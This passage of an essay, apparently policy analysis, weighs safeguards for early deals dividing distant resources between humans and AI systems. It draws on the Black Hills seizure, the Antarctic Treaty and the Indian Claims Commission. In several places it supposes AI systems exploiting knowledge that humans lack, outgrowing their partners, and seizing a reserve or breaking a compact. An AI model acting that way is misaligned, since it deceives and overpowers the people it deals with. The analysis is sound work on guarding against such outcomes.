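Forethought cautiously favours allowing some early deals, with several safeguards. One is to let people enter a deal only if they can show that they understand it. This would stop someone from selling a galaxy because she misread the contract or had missed a well-known fact. It would not help if only the AI systems knew of some use for the galaxy, because no human could write a test question about it. A test could also try to screen for good judgement, but Forethought points out that reasonable people already disagree about how much understanding to require for euthanasia or elective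 surgery. If only humanity's negotiators took the test, the results would show nothing about the billions of people they were binding.

A cap on how much anyone may trade limits the damage from every kind of error, including a failure to imagine how a resource could be used. Forethought gives the example of a cap at 10% of a person's eventual claim. Suppose humans and AI systems start with equal halves, and each may trade away at most a tenth of its holding of each resource. Humans then keep at least 45% of each resource, and so at least 45% of the total value at any *w*. But if people's present valuation is right, the cap prevents most of the gains from trade. Humans can swap only 5% of the distant resources for 5% of the near ones, which leaves each side with about 55 points instead of the 100 it could have had without the cap.

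The cap must cover all of a party's deals combined. If it applied to each deal separately, a party could sell a tenth of its remaining holding ten times and be left with only 35% of the original. The cap protects people only from their own sales. A 10% cap would have stopped Russians from selling most of their voucher shares, but managers could still have looted the companies.

Forethought also proposes cancelling deals that were badly conceived. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought would let judges cancel a deal if one party seriously misjudged it, given what was knowable at the time. The parties could also agree in advance to cancel if a particular future AI model found the deal unwise.

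This safeguard corrects deals based on bad reasoning, not deals that merely turned out badly. So if nobody could have known about a use of galaxies when the parties signed, the deal stands, however much humans lost. If only the AI systems knew, the result depends on whether "knowable" includes what they knew, and the drafters of a compact should state that it does. The drafters would also have to find a judge both sides could trust. Cancellation would come too late if the AI systems had already used up the galaxies.

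Under *staged renegotiation*, people don't have to decide now what resources in the distant future are worth. A first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with the rest negotiated near the end of that period. This limits mistakes about resources nobody can use yet. But Forethought warns that if one side is much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its strength. A party that got half under the first agreement might get less than a tenth under the second. Forethought also warns that both sides may race for a better position as the deadline approaches.

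Much depends on whether the old terms survive if new talks fail. If they lapse, the stronger side can refuse every offer until it gets what it wants. If the old terms stay in force until both sides agree to change them, the weaker side has a veto, at least formally.

### A veto that the stronger side ignored

The Sioux had a veto of this kind under the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868. The treaty set aside a large reservation for them, including the Black Hills of South Dakota, and made any later sale of that land invalid unless three-fourths of the adult men signed it. The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, available from FindLaw, describes what happened when miners came for the gold.

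In 1875 a government commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and refused to sell for less than $70 million. That November, President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop keeping miners out. After the fighting of 1876, the army took the weapons and horses of the Sioux who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. Congress then refused to pay for more food unless the Sioux gave up the hills. Only about 10% of the adult men signed the new agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877.

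The Sioux lost the hills because the United States could starve them and nobody could make it keep its word. They knew roughly what they had, and the treaty gave them a strong veto, but neither protected them. Telling people what galaxies are worth, or giving them a veto over new terms, would not protect them from an AI system in the position the United States was in.

### Antarctica's review clause

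Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty as a successful example of later review. It says the signatories included a review after 30 years partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) offers little support for this claim. The treaty took effect in June 1961 and had no expiry date. After 30 years, any country with a vote in the treaty's regular meetings could call a conference to review "the operation of the Treaty". A majority could approve an amendment there, but it would take effect only if every voting country ratified it. If they had not all done so within two years, any party could withdraw with two years' notice.

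The Antarctic Treaty has no clause on minerals. It suspends the dispute over territory. No country gave up its claim to part of Antarctica, and none can make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Nothing a country does there during that time counts for or against its claim.

The historian Beck describes seven rival claims, some overlapping, which neither superpower recognized. He cites John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years and thought that "fear of chaos" over these claims was a principal reason for the treaty. Uncertainty about resources may also have contributed, but sovereignty seems to have been the more pressing worry.

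Governments later took up minerals without using the review clause. After six years of talks, they agreed in 1988 on the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Its preamble mentions only the "possibility" that Antarctica has minerals worth extracting. The convention never took effect, because Australia and France turned against it. In October 1991 the treaty countries instead adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, which bans all mining except for scientific research. The original 30 years had run out that June, and nobody had called for a conference. The ban has no end date, but from 2048 any voting country may ask for a review.

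So governments agreed on how to use a continent without deciding who owned it, and changed the rules when their views changed. They had advantages that humans and AI systems might lack. Nobody could yet make money from Antarctic minerals, whereas AI systems might want to start using distant resources immediately. The treaty also gave inspectors access to every Antarctic station at any time, and human inspectors could not visit another galaxy. But a compact could copy the treaty's rule on territory, so that nobody acquires a claim to a galaxy by occupying it.

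### Paying for land a century later

A court can also reopen a deal long afterwards and order compensation. The United States did this on a large scale for Native American land, after tribes had given up nearly two billion acres in 370 treaties. President Truman said in 1946 that the government had paid a total of about $800 million for the land it bought from the tribes (Truman Library, 1946). That year, Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear the tribes' complaints.

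The grounds for reopening a land sale were unusually broad. The U.S. Congress (1946) let the Commission treat a treaty as if it had been revised for fraud, duress, an unconscionably low price, or a mistake by one or both sides. Tribes could also complain of a lack of "fair and honorable dealings" even if the government had broken no existing law. Claims could be of any age, but tribes had to file them within five years of the Act. As written, "mistake" might even have covered a tribe that did not know what its land could be used for.

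The remedy was much narrower. The Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report* (1978) explains that appraisers estimated the land's fair market value at the date of the treaty. The Commission awarded the difference between that value and what the tribe had received. It could award only money, and it deducted some of the government's later gifts to the tribe. A price below half the land's value counted as unconscionable. In one case, more than 130 years after an 1836 treaty, the Commission valued the land that tribes had ceded at 90 cents an acre. For another tract, ceded in July 1820, it used the value in March 1821, when the government proclaimed the treaty.

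Congress had expected the work to take ten years, but it took more than thirty. By September 1978 the Commission had dismissed 204 cases and made awards in 342, although some awards were still open to appeal. The awards came to $818 million, or about 41 cents for each of the two billion acres, and payment permanently ended the government's liability.

The Commission normally added no interest. In one earlier case, interest had come to $15 million on an award of $3 million, and a government lawyer warned that interest on all such claims could cost billions. A tribe could get interest only if it proved that the government had taken its land in the constitutional sense. The Sioux eventually proved this, and the courts awarded them $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus 5% a year. By 1980, simple interest came to about $88 million. With compound interest, the total award would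 have grown to about $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back.

### Does the old price repair the loss?

Paying a tribe the 1836 market value of its land can't compensate it for uses discovered later, because that price reflected only the uses buyers knew about at the time. Suppose a tribe sold land for 10 cents an acre when others would have paid a dollar, and somebody later found uranium worth $1,000 an acre. The Commission would have awarded the tribe 90 cents an acre. If the tribe had originally received the full dollar, the Commission would have awarded it nothing, even though it had missed out on the same uranium. Interest would compensate the tribe for the delay in receiving the 90 cents, but not for the uranium.

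Using the old value is defensible because the buyer may have found the new use through its own work, and it also took the risk that the land would prove worthless. If sellers could claim the later value when it rose and keep the original price when it fell, they would bear none of that risk. This defence fails if the buyer already knew about the use when it signed.

A compact could therefore value resources as of the date of signing, but use everything either side knew then. Suppose humans sold 45% of the distant resources for next to nothing because they thought *w* was 1. The AI systems would owe humans about 450 points if they knew *w* was 1,000, and nothing if neither side knew. The compact should also set a low threshold for reopening a deal. If it copied the Commission's rule about half the value, humans who received only the near resources could complain only if *w* was above 300,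 because at 300 a fair share is worth 200 points, twice the 100 they hold.

AI systems might be unable to deliver a generous award. Humans would already have the nearby resources, so AI systems could probably make up a loss of 450 points only by handing over galaxies, and they would need to have kept enough galaxies unused.

### Signing now and dividing later

A reserve would deal with both the shrinking surplus and the risk that nothing is left to return. The parties could sign while they are still evenly matched, with humans taking the near resources and AI systems taking 55% of the distant ones. The other 45% would stay unused for a century while people learned how galaxies could be useful. If *w* turned out to be 1,000, humans would keep the whole reserve. If it was 200, they would need only 25% of the distant resources, and the AI systems could have the 20% left in the reserve. If it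 was 100 or less, the AI systems could have the whole reserve, but they would have lost a century's use of it.

It matters who owns the reserve in the meantime. If nobody owned it, the parties would have to divide it later, when the AI systems would probably be much stronger. If humans owned it from the start, AI systems would have to ask for it, and people could keep it by refusing. The AI systems could fairly object that humans might then demand a huge price for galaxies they had no use for. The parties could answer this by fixing the price of any release when they sign. Neither human ownership nor a fixed price would stop an AI system that was strong enough to take the reserve and willing to break the compact.
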